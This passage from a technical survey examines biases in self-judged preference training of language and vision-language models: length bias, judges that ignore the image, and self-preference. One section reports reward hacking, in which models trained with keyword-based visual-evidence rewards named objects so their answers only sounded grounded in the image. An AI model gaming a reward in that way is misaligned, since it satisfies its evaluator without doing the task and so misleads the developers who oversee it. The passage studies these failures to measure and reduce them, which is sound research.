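A developer can distinguish the two causes by also training on pairs matched for length. If the model's answers still get longer, the length gap in the labels isn't the cause. In self-judged training, both causes can act together. If the spread of lengths grows along with the average, the next set of pairs will have a wider length gap even if the judge's preference for longer answers stays the same.

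### Choosing the shorter of near-equal responses

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* controls length when it selects pairs. It treats responses with scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest of them, then rejects the longest of those near the bottom. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the two tiers are

$$\text{top: } \left[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\right] \qquad \text{bottom: } \left[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\right]$$

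The parameter $\rho$ sets the width of each tier as a share of the range between the two scores. Setting it to 0 switches the control off.

Suppose the model describes a photograph seven times, and the judge's eleven scores for each description average as follows. The figures are invented.

| Response | Average score | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.64 | 210 |
| B | 4.55 | 120 |
| C | 4.27 | 95 |
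| D | 3.91 | 150 |
| E | 3.45 | 60 |
| F | 3.18 | 130 |
| G | 3.09 | 40 |

The scores span 1.55 points. With $\rho = 0.1$, the top tier starts at 4.48 and contains A and B, while the bottom tier ends at 3.25 and contains F and G. The rule chooses B, the shorter response in the top tier, and rejects F, the longer response in the bottom tier.

| $\rho$ | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected, words | Chosen minus rejected, score |
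|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | G | +170 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | B | F | −10 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | C | F | −35 | 1.09 |

A small $\rho$ removes almost all of the length gap here and keeps most of the score difference. At $\rho = 0.3$, the rule skips two responses that the judge rated higher, and the chosen response is now shorter than the rejected one.

The rule is weakest when all the scores are close. If they span only 0.2 points, $\rho = 0.1$ gives tiers 0.02 wide, but an average of eleven whole-number scores changes in steps of about 0.09. Each tier then contains only responses with the same average, so a small length bias in the scores can still determine the pair.

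The paper tested different settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using Yuan and colleagues' method, which doesn't train the judge. The fourth-round models below all start from the same third-round model. As before, the win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
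| Round 4, $\rho = 0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Round 4, filter at 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

With $\rho = 0.3$, the raw win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell by 2.6 points from round 3. In the regression, the answers' shorter length accounted for more than the whole drop, so the length-controlled rate rose by 1.0 point. When training had no length control, the raw rate rose by 1.5 points and the length-controlled rate barely changed. A developer who looked only at the raw rate would therefore have picked the setting with the longest answers.

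The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 35% has a standard error of about 1.7 points if each prompt is scored as a win or a loss. The length-controlled win rates are therefore too close to rank the settings reliably. The changes in length and raw win rate are clearer.

One round without length control lengthened the answers by 5%, much less than in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers already averaged 1,899 characters before this training, so they may have had less room to grow. When the method also trained the judge, it needed stronger length control. A fourth round with $\rho = 0$ raised the average from 2,064 to 2,212 characters, while $\rho = 0.4$ lowered it to 2,003.

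An outside judge can have the same bias. When the developers used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to select the pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell from 25.47% before DPO to 24.63% after one round, whereas it rose to 27.85% with the self-judge. They suggest that the reward model's length bias may explain the lower win rate.

### Adding length to the reward or the loss

SERL includes length in the reward. The model compares four of its own responses in pairs, several times per pair, and a response gets credit for each win. The credit is the loser's length divided by the winner's, and it counts only if the winner is between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the loser. Against a 100-word loser, a 90-word winner gets 1.11, a 110-word winner gets 0.91, and a 130-word winner gets nothing.

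The limit discards many comparisons. If response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, only about a third of pairs fall within it. As Ou and colleagues write the formula, a discarded comparison still counts in the denominator, so a response much longer or shorter than the other three gets a reward of zero even if the judge prefers it every time. This keeps lengths close together, but it also penalises a response for being the only one long enough to answer a hard question well.

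During training on summaries, the average output grew past 1,000 tokens within a few iterations without this control, but stayed near 600 with it. On AlpacaEval 2, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% while the average answer shortened from 3,100 to 3,017 characters, so longer answers can't explain that improvement.

Park and colleagues instead add the term $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Length then accounts for part of the preference, and the model has to learn only the rest. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen response 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term equals 0.4. At the start of training, this lowers the factor that scales the pair's gradient from 0.50 to 0.40. If the chosen response is 40 tokens shorter,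 the factor rises to 0.60. Unlike in SERL, the pair still counts, but the model learns more when the shorter response wins.

On the dialogue data, the corrected run kept improving through two passes and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO at almost half the length, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to prefer longer answers. When Park and colleagues compared runs with the same $\beta$, the correction made no statistically significant difference to win rates on either dataset. When they compared runs with similar answer lengths, the corrected runs had higher win rates, by as much as nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

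This correction also counteracts length growth caused by DPO itself, whereas pair selection can only change the labels. But no single value of $\alpha$ suits every prompt, because a fixed penalty per token treats a request for a one-line caption the same as a request to describe everything in a scene.

### Newer judges and over-correction

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much length bias remains in text judges, so a judge that passes one length test may fail another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, and below 0.005 in 17 of them. That result covers only one judge prompt and one way of varying length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still found verbosity bias in all five 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their position bias had almost disappeared.

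Judges that look at images seem to favour longer responses even more. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) gave five multimodal judges pairs of responses with the same meaning, one wordier than the other. The added words affected the judges more than a change in order did, and some judges strongly favoured the wordier version. Because both versions had the same meaning, the judges can't have favoured the wordier one for being more complete.

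Laskar and colleagues tested how often vision-language judges preferred an answer that was longer but wrong. For open models, the rate was 34% to 43% on general image questions and 50% to 71% on chart questions. The rates on general questions are weak evidence of bias in the judges, because a weak judge and a strong one had similar rates. InternVL-3.5-1B, which did no better than guessing on those pairs (50% correct), had a rate of 37%, and the much more accurate Qwen3-VL-32B had a rate of 39%. Both rates may mostly reflect how often the wrong answer in that benchmark is the longer one.

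On charts, the same InternVL model scored 50% and Gemma-3-27B scored 71%, which looks more like a real preference for longer responses. However, GPT-5's choices are used as the "right" answers there, so a judge can score high by giving more weight to detail than GPT-5 does.

Developers who train a judge to ignore length can bias it against longer responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five text reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a concise correct one (171 words) and with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A judge without length bias would prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

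All five reward models had a significant length bias, but in different directions. An older one, based on DeBERTa, often preferred a long correct solution to an incorrect one, but performed at chance when the two were similar in length. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, did worse when the correct solution was long, sometimes ranking a short incorrect one above it.

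Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by editing the reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the average activation for concise correct solutions from the average for wordy ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector $p$. They then removed that direction from each activation $h$ before the model computed its reward:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new problems, the edit reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. These models output a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit would work on a self-judge that writes its verdict in words.

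Over-correcting for length is a particular problem for image descriptions, because a length penalty applies to true details as well as invented ones. If the judge prefers "Three mugs and a newspaper" to "Three mugs, one blue and two white, beside a folded newspaper" because it is shorter, training teaches the model to leave out colours it identified correctly. A test made only of padded responses won't detect this, because a judge that always prefers the shorter response would get a perfect score. The test should also include pairs in which the shorter response omits something true that the user asked for.

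## Judging the words instead of the image

A multimodal self-judge can pick the response that sounds more plausible without checking it against the image. Suppose a photograph shows only three mugs and a newspaper, and one of two responses adds a silver spoon. Spoons and mugs often go together, so the addition sounds natural and the judge could prefer that response. Controlling for length doesn't prevent this mistake, because it can happen even when both responses are equally long.

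### How plausible text can win

A simple way to describe the problem is to write the log-odds that the judge picks response 1 over response 2 as

$$t + v(I)$$

where $t$ is how much more plausible response 1 sounds from the text alone, and $v(I)$ is what the image $I$ contributes. A judge that ignores the image has $v(I) = 0$ for every photograph. Partial use of the image can also be too little. If $t = 0.8$ in favour of the response with the spoon and $v(I) = -0.5$, the judge still picks the invented spoon 57% of the time, compared with 69% if it had no photograph.

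A judge that ignores the image can still look accurate. Suppose that in each pair, one response mentions a spoon and the other doesn't, and that 70% of the photographs show a spoon on the table. A judge that always prefers the response with the spoon is right on 70% of the pairs without using the images. DPO then makes the model more likely to mention a spoon for every photograph, including the 30% without one, because the labels favor the spoon whether or not it is there. If only 20% of the photographs showed a spoon, the same judge would be right 20% of the time.

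*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes this pattern in multimodal reward models, which are outside judges. It reports that text-only shortcuts gave high accuracy on data like the training set but generalised poorly to other data. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two other judges gave high scores to fluent responses with miscounted objects, wrong colours or invented details. The examples don't establish how often this error occurs.

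### Removing or replacing the image

To measure how much a judge uses the image, a developer can run it four times on each pair of responses in a sample, with the same text in the same order. The first two runs use the original image, the third a blank one and the fourth an unrelated photograph. Comparing the first two runs shows how often the verdict changes by chance. If removing or replacing the image changes verdicts no more often than chance does, the test gives no evidence that the judge uses the image on these pairs.

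The share of changed verdicts also limits how much the image can improve the judge's accuracy. If a verdict stays the same, so does its correctness. A judge that changes 12% of its verdicts when the image is blanked out therefore gains at most 12 percentage points of accuracy from the image. If 9% of all verdicts are correct only with the image and 3% are correct only without it, the gain is 6 points.

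Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, ran this kind of test on judges that evaluate one written explanation at a time. Replacing the image with a blank one changed 77% of verdicts from four proprietary judges, but only 24% from four open judges with 7 to 11 billion parameters. An unrelated image changed 57% of the proprietary judges' verdicts and 41% of the open judges' verdicts. The proprietary judges reacted more to a missing image than to a wrong one, so a blank image partly tests whether the judge notices that the image is missing.

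Khanbayov and Kurban also cite work by Zou and colleagues in which giving judges the image raised their accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a set of multimodal preference pairs, by less than 5%.

Lee and colleagues tested 26 judges that score responses from 1 to 10. If a response gets $y$ with the right image and $\hat{y}$ without it, their measure is the average of

$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}$$

which is the share of the points above the minimum that the judge takes away. A drop from 8 to 6, for example, counts as 29%.

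| Judge | Points removed, black image | Points removed, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 91% | 96% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34% | 62% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 28% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10% | 29% |
| Average of all tested configurations | 29% | 52% |

The large differences between strong models suggest that general ability doesn't guarantee visual grounding. Letting a model reason before scoring usually helped, but Qwen3-VL-8B deducted 18% of the points for a black image when it reasoned and 34% when it didn't. Asking judges to inspect the question, image and response one by one raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's overall reliability score from 0.66 to 0.73, but barely changed LLaVA-Critic-7B's.

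These figures measure drops in score, so they don't show how many preference labels would change. If both responses in a pair lose two points, the label stays the same.

### Why an unchanged verdict can mislead

An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the judge ignored the image either. The more plausible response is often the correct one, so a judge can reach the same verdict with or without looking. A more precise test edits the image so that a false claim becomes true, for example by adding a fourth mug to the photograph when the response says "four". Khanbayov and Kurban subtract the changes that a harmless re-encoding of the image also causes:

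$$\text{grounding score} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

Across nine judges, the meaningful edits changed 41.0% of verdicts on average and re-encoding changed 3.8%.

Even this score can make a judge look worse than it is, because the judge can only change its verdict in response to an edit it perceives. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a detection test on the original image, which measures how often the judge scores a correct explanation above a copy with one false visual claim. A judge that can't see the image should do this at most half the time. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision did it every time, yet its grounding score was 0. Someone who ran only the edit test would have concluded that it ignored the images.

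On charts and visual illusions, the typical judge followed only about half of the edits to details it could read. This estimate combines the results of the two tests and rests on several modelling assumptions. Gemini-3.5-Flash did best overall, with an average grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 87%.

A developer can adapt this to a pairwise self-judge by asking it to choose between "three mugs" and "four mugs", first with a photograph of three mugs and then with a photograph of four. The judge should choose the correct response both times, whichever response comes first. Because the responses differ by one word, the judge has little besides the image on which to base its choice.

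### A video judge that reads its own description

*ISR-DPO* tries to improve visual grounding by giving the judge a written description of the video. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model through nine rounds of DPO, all with the same 17,000 video prompts. The first round used existing preference data, and the other eight used pairs that the model had judged itself.

In each self-judged round, the current model $\pi_t$ samples two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a question $x$ about a video $V$. It also revises its previous description of the video, $c_{t-1}$, and then uses the new one to judge the responses:

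$$c_t \sim \pi_t(V, c_{t-1}), \qquad (y_w, y_l) \sim \pi_t(V, x, c_t, y_1, y_2)$$

The judge is prompted to choose the preferred or "least wrong" answer and give an explanation. DPO then trains on the video, the question and the two responses, but not the description.

The researchers compared four versions of the judge on seven sets of video questions. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy of the trained models.

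| Description given to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before any self-judging | 70.2% |
| None (plain self-judging) | 75.6% |
| Written once and reused | 76.2% |
| Written afresh every round | 75.8% |
| Revised every round (ISR-DPO) | 77.0% |

Plain self-judging produced 5.4 of the 6.8 points of improvement, and the revised description added the other 1.4. None of these runs replaced the judge's verdicts with random ones, so the 5.4 points may not all come from the judge's choices.

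The description had a clearer effect on length. As the rounds went on, the judge with a description chose shorter responses than the plain self-judge. The ratio of chosen to rejected length also stayed lower throughout, and the trained model gave shorter answers on the benchmarks. GPT-4 compared the two ninth-round models' answers with reference answers and preferred the ISR-DPO model on every benchmark.

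One example shows how extra length can hide an error. When asked for the weight of a discus, the plain self-judged model gave a long answer that listed 5, 5.5 and 6 kg and attributed these figures to the video. The on-screen text showed 1.5 kg, which the ISR-DPO model reported.

The researchers also compared the judges' choices with human choices on 100 questions, each with 15 annotators. The judge with a description agreed with people 75% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 83%, which is well above chance. The plain self-judge agreed with them 59% of the time, with an interval of about 49% to 69%, so it may have done no better than chance.

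If we treat the two results as independent samples, the interval for the 16-point difference is about 3 to 29 points. The description judge was probably better, but by an uncertain amount. For the plain self-judge, the expected first DPO step could be anywhere from zero to about 0.37 times the step that perfect labels would give.

Higher agreement may also be partly due to response length. Annotators were told to penalise unnecessary sentences as well as claims that the video didn't support. A judge that had stopped favouring long responses would therefore agree with them more often, even if it used the video no more than before. Running the image-removal test on both judges, with the description held fixed, would help to separate these explanations.

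### Whether a wrong description can mislead the judge

A judge that has a description can rely on it instead of the video. In one of the paper's examples, the model first described the fish in a video as betta fish, then called them goldfish in the fifth round and suggested particular goldfish varieties in the ninth. If the later descriptions are right, a judge that relied on the first one would have rejected a correct answer that said "goldfish".

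The prompt for revising the description includes a warning that the previous version may contain irrelevant or inappropriate words, but the judge prompt has no such warning. The model writes the description without seeing the question or the responses, so the responses can't influence the description, but the description may omit the detail the question is about.

The ablation offers some evidence that descriptions can lower accuracy. On two of the seven benchmarks, accuracy was lower when the model wrote a new description every round than when it had none, by 1.3 points on SSV2 and 0.6 on WebVid. *ISR-DPO* suggests that the new descriptions shifted attention between details from round to round. But differences this small could have other causes, and no condition used a deliberately wrong description.

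*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made judges more likely to accept it, even though the image, question and answer stayed the same. The effect appeared across 14 judges from five model families. Its size may differ for ISR-DPO, because these explanations were written to support an answer, while ISR-DPO's description covers only what is in the video.

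Even accurate text can change a judge's scores. When Lee and colleagues added a detailed, correct caption to the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores shifted by an average of 27% of the largest possible change. The scores should have stayed the same, because the judge already had the image.

A developer can measure the risk directly by changing one fact in the description, such as "goldfish" to "betta fish", while keeping the video and responses fixed. If the verdict changes to match the false description, the judge is relying on the description over the video. *MJ1* (2026) similarly has an outside judge record visual observations before checking each response's claims against them, so the same test would apply there.

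### Adding an image-match score

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, brought in a second model to measure how well the text matches the image. Their method, CSR, doesn't ask for a verdict in words. It scores each sentence $s$ by combining the probability that the model gives it with an image-match score from CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space:

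$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I(I), F_T(s)),\,0\big), \qquad R_T(s) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, I, s_{<k})$$

$F_I$ and $F_T$ are CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, and the cosine measures how closely they align. $R_T$ is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's $N$ tokens, each given the preceding text. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the image score gets most of the weight.

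The model generates several versions of each sentence and continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The completed response with the highest total score becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Zhou and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and repeated the cycle for three rounds with LLaVA-1.5.

The formula depends heavily on the scale of its two parts. With the formula as written, a one-point difference in $R_I$ changes the total by 0.9, while $R_T$ can never contribute more than 0.1, so the CLIP score would determine almost every comparison. The average rewards in the paper are near 0.5, so the code probably uses a different scale.

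The experiments suggest that both parts matter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score across benchmarks rose from 66.6 to 67.5 with the image score alone, to 68.5 with the model's probability alone, and to 72.4 with both.

Zhou and colleagues also tested plain self-judging, in which LLaVA-1.5 sampled two responses and picked the better one. LLaVA-in-the-Wild in the table is a set of 60 open-ended questions about 24 images.

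| Model | Captions with an invented object | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8% | 63.4 |
| With plain self-judging | 24.0% | 61.2 |
| With CSR | 21.0% | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.3% | 70.7 |
| With plain self-judging | 37.0% | 65.6 |
| With CSR | 28.0% | 74.7 |

This result is some evidence against the idea that self-judges ignore images. Plain self-judging halved the share of 7B captions with an invented object. CSR lowered it by 3 points more, but that difference is within sampling error on 500 images. With the 13B model, CSR had a clearer lead of 9 points. CSR with $\lambda = 0.1$, which relies mostly on the model's own sentence probability, did much worse than plain self-judging. It left an invented object in 40.8% of 7B captions, so a model's verdict in words is evidently a different signal from its confidence in its text.

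But plain self-judging lowered the open-ended score for both models, by 2.2 and 5.1 points. With only 60 questions, the 2.2-point drop could be noise, though both scores fell. These results show that training on the judge's labels can reduce invented objects in captions while other answers get worse. The reduction doesn't establish that the judge used the image well, because a model can invent fewer objects by naming fewer objects, and this caption measure doesn't penalise it for leaving real ones out.

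As a visual check, CLIP may miss the same details as LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP vision encoder. The CLIP score also measures overall similarity and doesn't verify counts, so "three mugs" and "four mugs" may match a photograph of mugs almost equally well.

### Checking one claim at a time

Checking each claim separately is another way to reduce the influence of fluent wording. RLAIF-V (2024) splits a response into short claims, turns each into a yes-or-no question about the image, and has a model answer it. The response with fewer rejected claims is preferred. In the mug example, the judge would answer "Is there a spoon on the table?" instead of comparing two complete descriptions.

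RLAIF-V used another open model, LLaVA-NeXT, as the checker for its 7-billion-parameter model. *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports in its comparison that the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.7% to 16.0% on Object HalBench, a test of 300 image descriptions. On AMBER, a separate test, the model mentioned 50.4% of the objects it should have, compared with 50.1% before, so it hadn't improved by saying less.

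RLAIF-V also had a 12-billion-parameter model check its own claims, and reported that training on this feedback brought the model's hallucination rate below GPT-4V's. This supports self-checking when the model is good enough to answer the separate questions, but weaker models may not be. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects it had hallucinated, it rejected only about 39% of them.

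Counting rejected claims also shifts the length bias towards shorter responses. A response with two correct claims beats one with nine correct claims and one error, even if the user asked for a full description. If the judge uses the share of rejected claims instead, adding many safe statements makes an error count for less. In the hospital study, Liu and colleagues limited this problem by pairing summaries with similar numbers of claims.

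No way of dividing up the text helps if the checker misperceives the image. Khanbayov and Kurban cite the VL-RewardBench study's finding that most errors by multimodal judges come from perception, not reasoning. They also report that the strongest model reached 75% to 80% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a newer test that includes image editing, compared with over 90% for people. A longer explanation from the judge may therefore do little to correct perceptual errors, since it can repeat the same misreading.

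### Comparing the model with and without the image

IRIS builds the image-removal test into the labelling itself. It measures how the model's probability for a response has changed since the previous version, once with the image and once without:

$$r_{\text{image}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid I,x)}, \qquad r_{\text{text}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid \varnothing,x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid \varnothing,x)}$$

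Here $\varnothing$ means no image, and each log-probability is an average per token, which removes the direct effect of length. The score is

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

with $\gamma = 0.7$. The following figures are invented.

| Response | $r_{\text{image}}$ | $r_{\text{text}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three mugs and a newspaper." | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
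| "Three mugs, a newspaper and a silver spoon." | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The response with the spoon has the higher image-based reward, but it ranks lower after the penalty because its probability rose much more without the photograph.

The penalty measures a change in reliance on text, however, not the total reliance. Let $G = \log\pi(y \mid I,x) - \log\pi(y \mid \varnothing,x)$ be the support that the image adds to a response. Rearranging the formulas gives

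$$r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}} = G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}$$

so the penalty applies only if the image supports the response less than it did in the previous version. If both versions add spoons out of the same habit, that habit escapes the penalty.

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 5,700 examples from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected hallucinations. They then ran two rounds of DPO. In each round, they sampled five responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They also added a loss term that makes the chosen response more likely with the original image than with a degraded one.

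After fine-tuning, 24.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's Object HalBench descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 8.7% after both rounds. Ranking responses by $r_{\text{image}}$ alone gave a share of 14.1%, and ranking them by $r_{\text{text}}$ alone gave 15.2%. Coverage on AMBER was 51.1% after both rounds, slightly above the original model's 50.1%.

The last figure is surprising because those labels made no direct use of the image, so much of the improvement must have come from other parts of the procedure. The extra loss term is one likely source. Removing only a stabilising term from the full method raised the final rate to 10.2%, while removing the extra loss term as well raised it to 18.0%. Putting visual grounding into the training loss may help even when the labels are poorly grounded.

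IRIS uses probabilities, so its results don't show how well a model judges in words. It also relies on human information, since its fine-tuning examples contain human corrections and some of the corrected answers also serve as chosen responses.

### Rewarding the appearance of visual evidence

A judge designed to reward visual evidence can still make the problem worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with automatic rewards from outside the model. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without doing the task properly. In their safety test, the model had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

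One reward checked the answer by matching keywords against a reference. Another also gave credit for mentioning visual evidence and penalised hallucinations, but it checked the evidence with keywords too. The table shows the share of responses that the evaluator, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as reward hacking.

| Size of trained model | Answer check | Answer check and keyword check for visual evidence |
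|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The visual check made reward hacking more common at every size. A model could satisfy it by naming objects without using them correctly, so training encouraged text that only sounded grounded in the image. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of shortcut in a broader class where a model satisfies the evaluator without doing the perception the task requires.

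A self-judge could create the same incentive if it gives credit for colours, positions and named objects without checking them. Visual criteria in the judge's prompt, such as SIMA's, help only to the extent that the judge uses them to check the response against the image or a reliable reference.

On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a multimodal judge. Adding visual evidence to the reward then lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the task changed along with the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B also both supplied the visual reward and evaluated the results, so part of the decline could reflect responses that suited that judge.

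## Preference for text the model finds familiar

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model one answer it wrote and one written by another model or a person, then comparing its choices with human or other reference judgments. In self-judged training, the model normally wrote both answers, so authorship can't explain why it prefers one. It may still prefer the answer whose wording it assigns a higher probability.

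Suppose the log-odds that the judge picks response 1 over response 2 are

$$q + s(A_1 - A_2) + \lambda(\ell_1 - \ell_2)$$

Here $q$ is how strongly the judge favours response 1 on its merits, $s$ is the strength of self-preference, and $A_i$ is 1 if the judge wrote response $i$ and 0 if it didn't. The average log-probability per token that the judge assigns to response $i$ is $\ell_i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of familiarity. When the judge wrote both responses, $A_1 = A_2$ and the middle term is zero, however large $s$ is. The last term remains unless $\ell_1 = \ell_2$.

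### Perplexity and the judge's verdict

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, I, y_{<t})\right) = e^{-\ell}$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a mug with a small cactus in it and asked what the mug contains. It samples two four-token answers that differ only in the last token. For illustration, say it gives each of the first three tokens a probability of 0.5.

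| Answer | Probability of the last token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "It contains coffee" | 0.60 | 1.91 |
| "It contains cactus" | 0.05 | 3.56 |

The difference in average log-probability is $\ln(0.60/0.05)/4 = 0.62$ in favour of coffee. If the image gives the judge a preference of 0.4 for the cactus, the correct answer, and $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds for the cactus are $0.4 - 0.62 = -0.22$. The judge then picks the cactus 44% of the time, compared with 60% if familiarity had no effect. The expected first DPO step changes from 0.20 towards the cactus to 0.11 towards coffee, even though the image still influences the judge.

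Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this effect in text-only models. They used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' responses. For each of six open models, they grouped the pairs by the difference between the two responses' perplexity and compared the model's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six models favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. For most of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the responses was their own.

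Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity text more than people did, though they had written none of the responses. This is the most relevant result for self-judged training because it doesn't depend on a difference in authorship. But Wataoka and colleagues did not vary perplexity while holding other features constant, so something that accompanies low perplexity, such as a conventional format, could explain the verdicts.

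Other work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared text judges' preferences with differences in log-perplexity between answers in different languages, and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4, which account for 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge it examined in detail still leaned towards English answers when the perplexity difference was the same.

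### The dispute over self-preference

Early evidence suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues said this correlation did not prove that recognition caused the preference.

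A model that writes better answers should choose them more often, so a high rate of choosing its own work isn't evidence of bias. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the model's choices with human ones. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its response, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other response. The paper reports the difference, 0.52, as GPT-4's self-preference.

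That figure can overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%, and GPT-4 chose its own in 2,012, or 90%. It made 160 mistakes in its own favour and 108 against itself. The agreement rates differ so much mainly because people rarely preferred the other response, so a similar number of mistakes makes up a much larger share of those pairs.

In 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether hard questions explain apparent self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse. Only the extra probability of choosing its own counts as self-preference:

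$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. The remaining effect varied greatly across models and tasks. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
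|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The first row covers one of the datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, and the apparent self-preference reversed there. The last two rows show that substantial self-preference can remain after the control. But the part that Roytburg and colleagues subtract is still a problem for a self-judge. If Qwen2.5 picks wrong answers to hard questions nearly as often when another model wrote them, making authorship equal will not stop it from mislabelling those pairs.

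### Other measurements and attempts to reduce it

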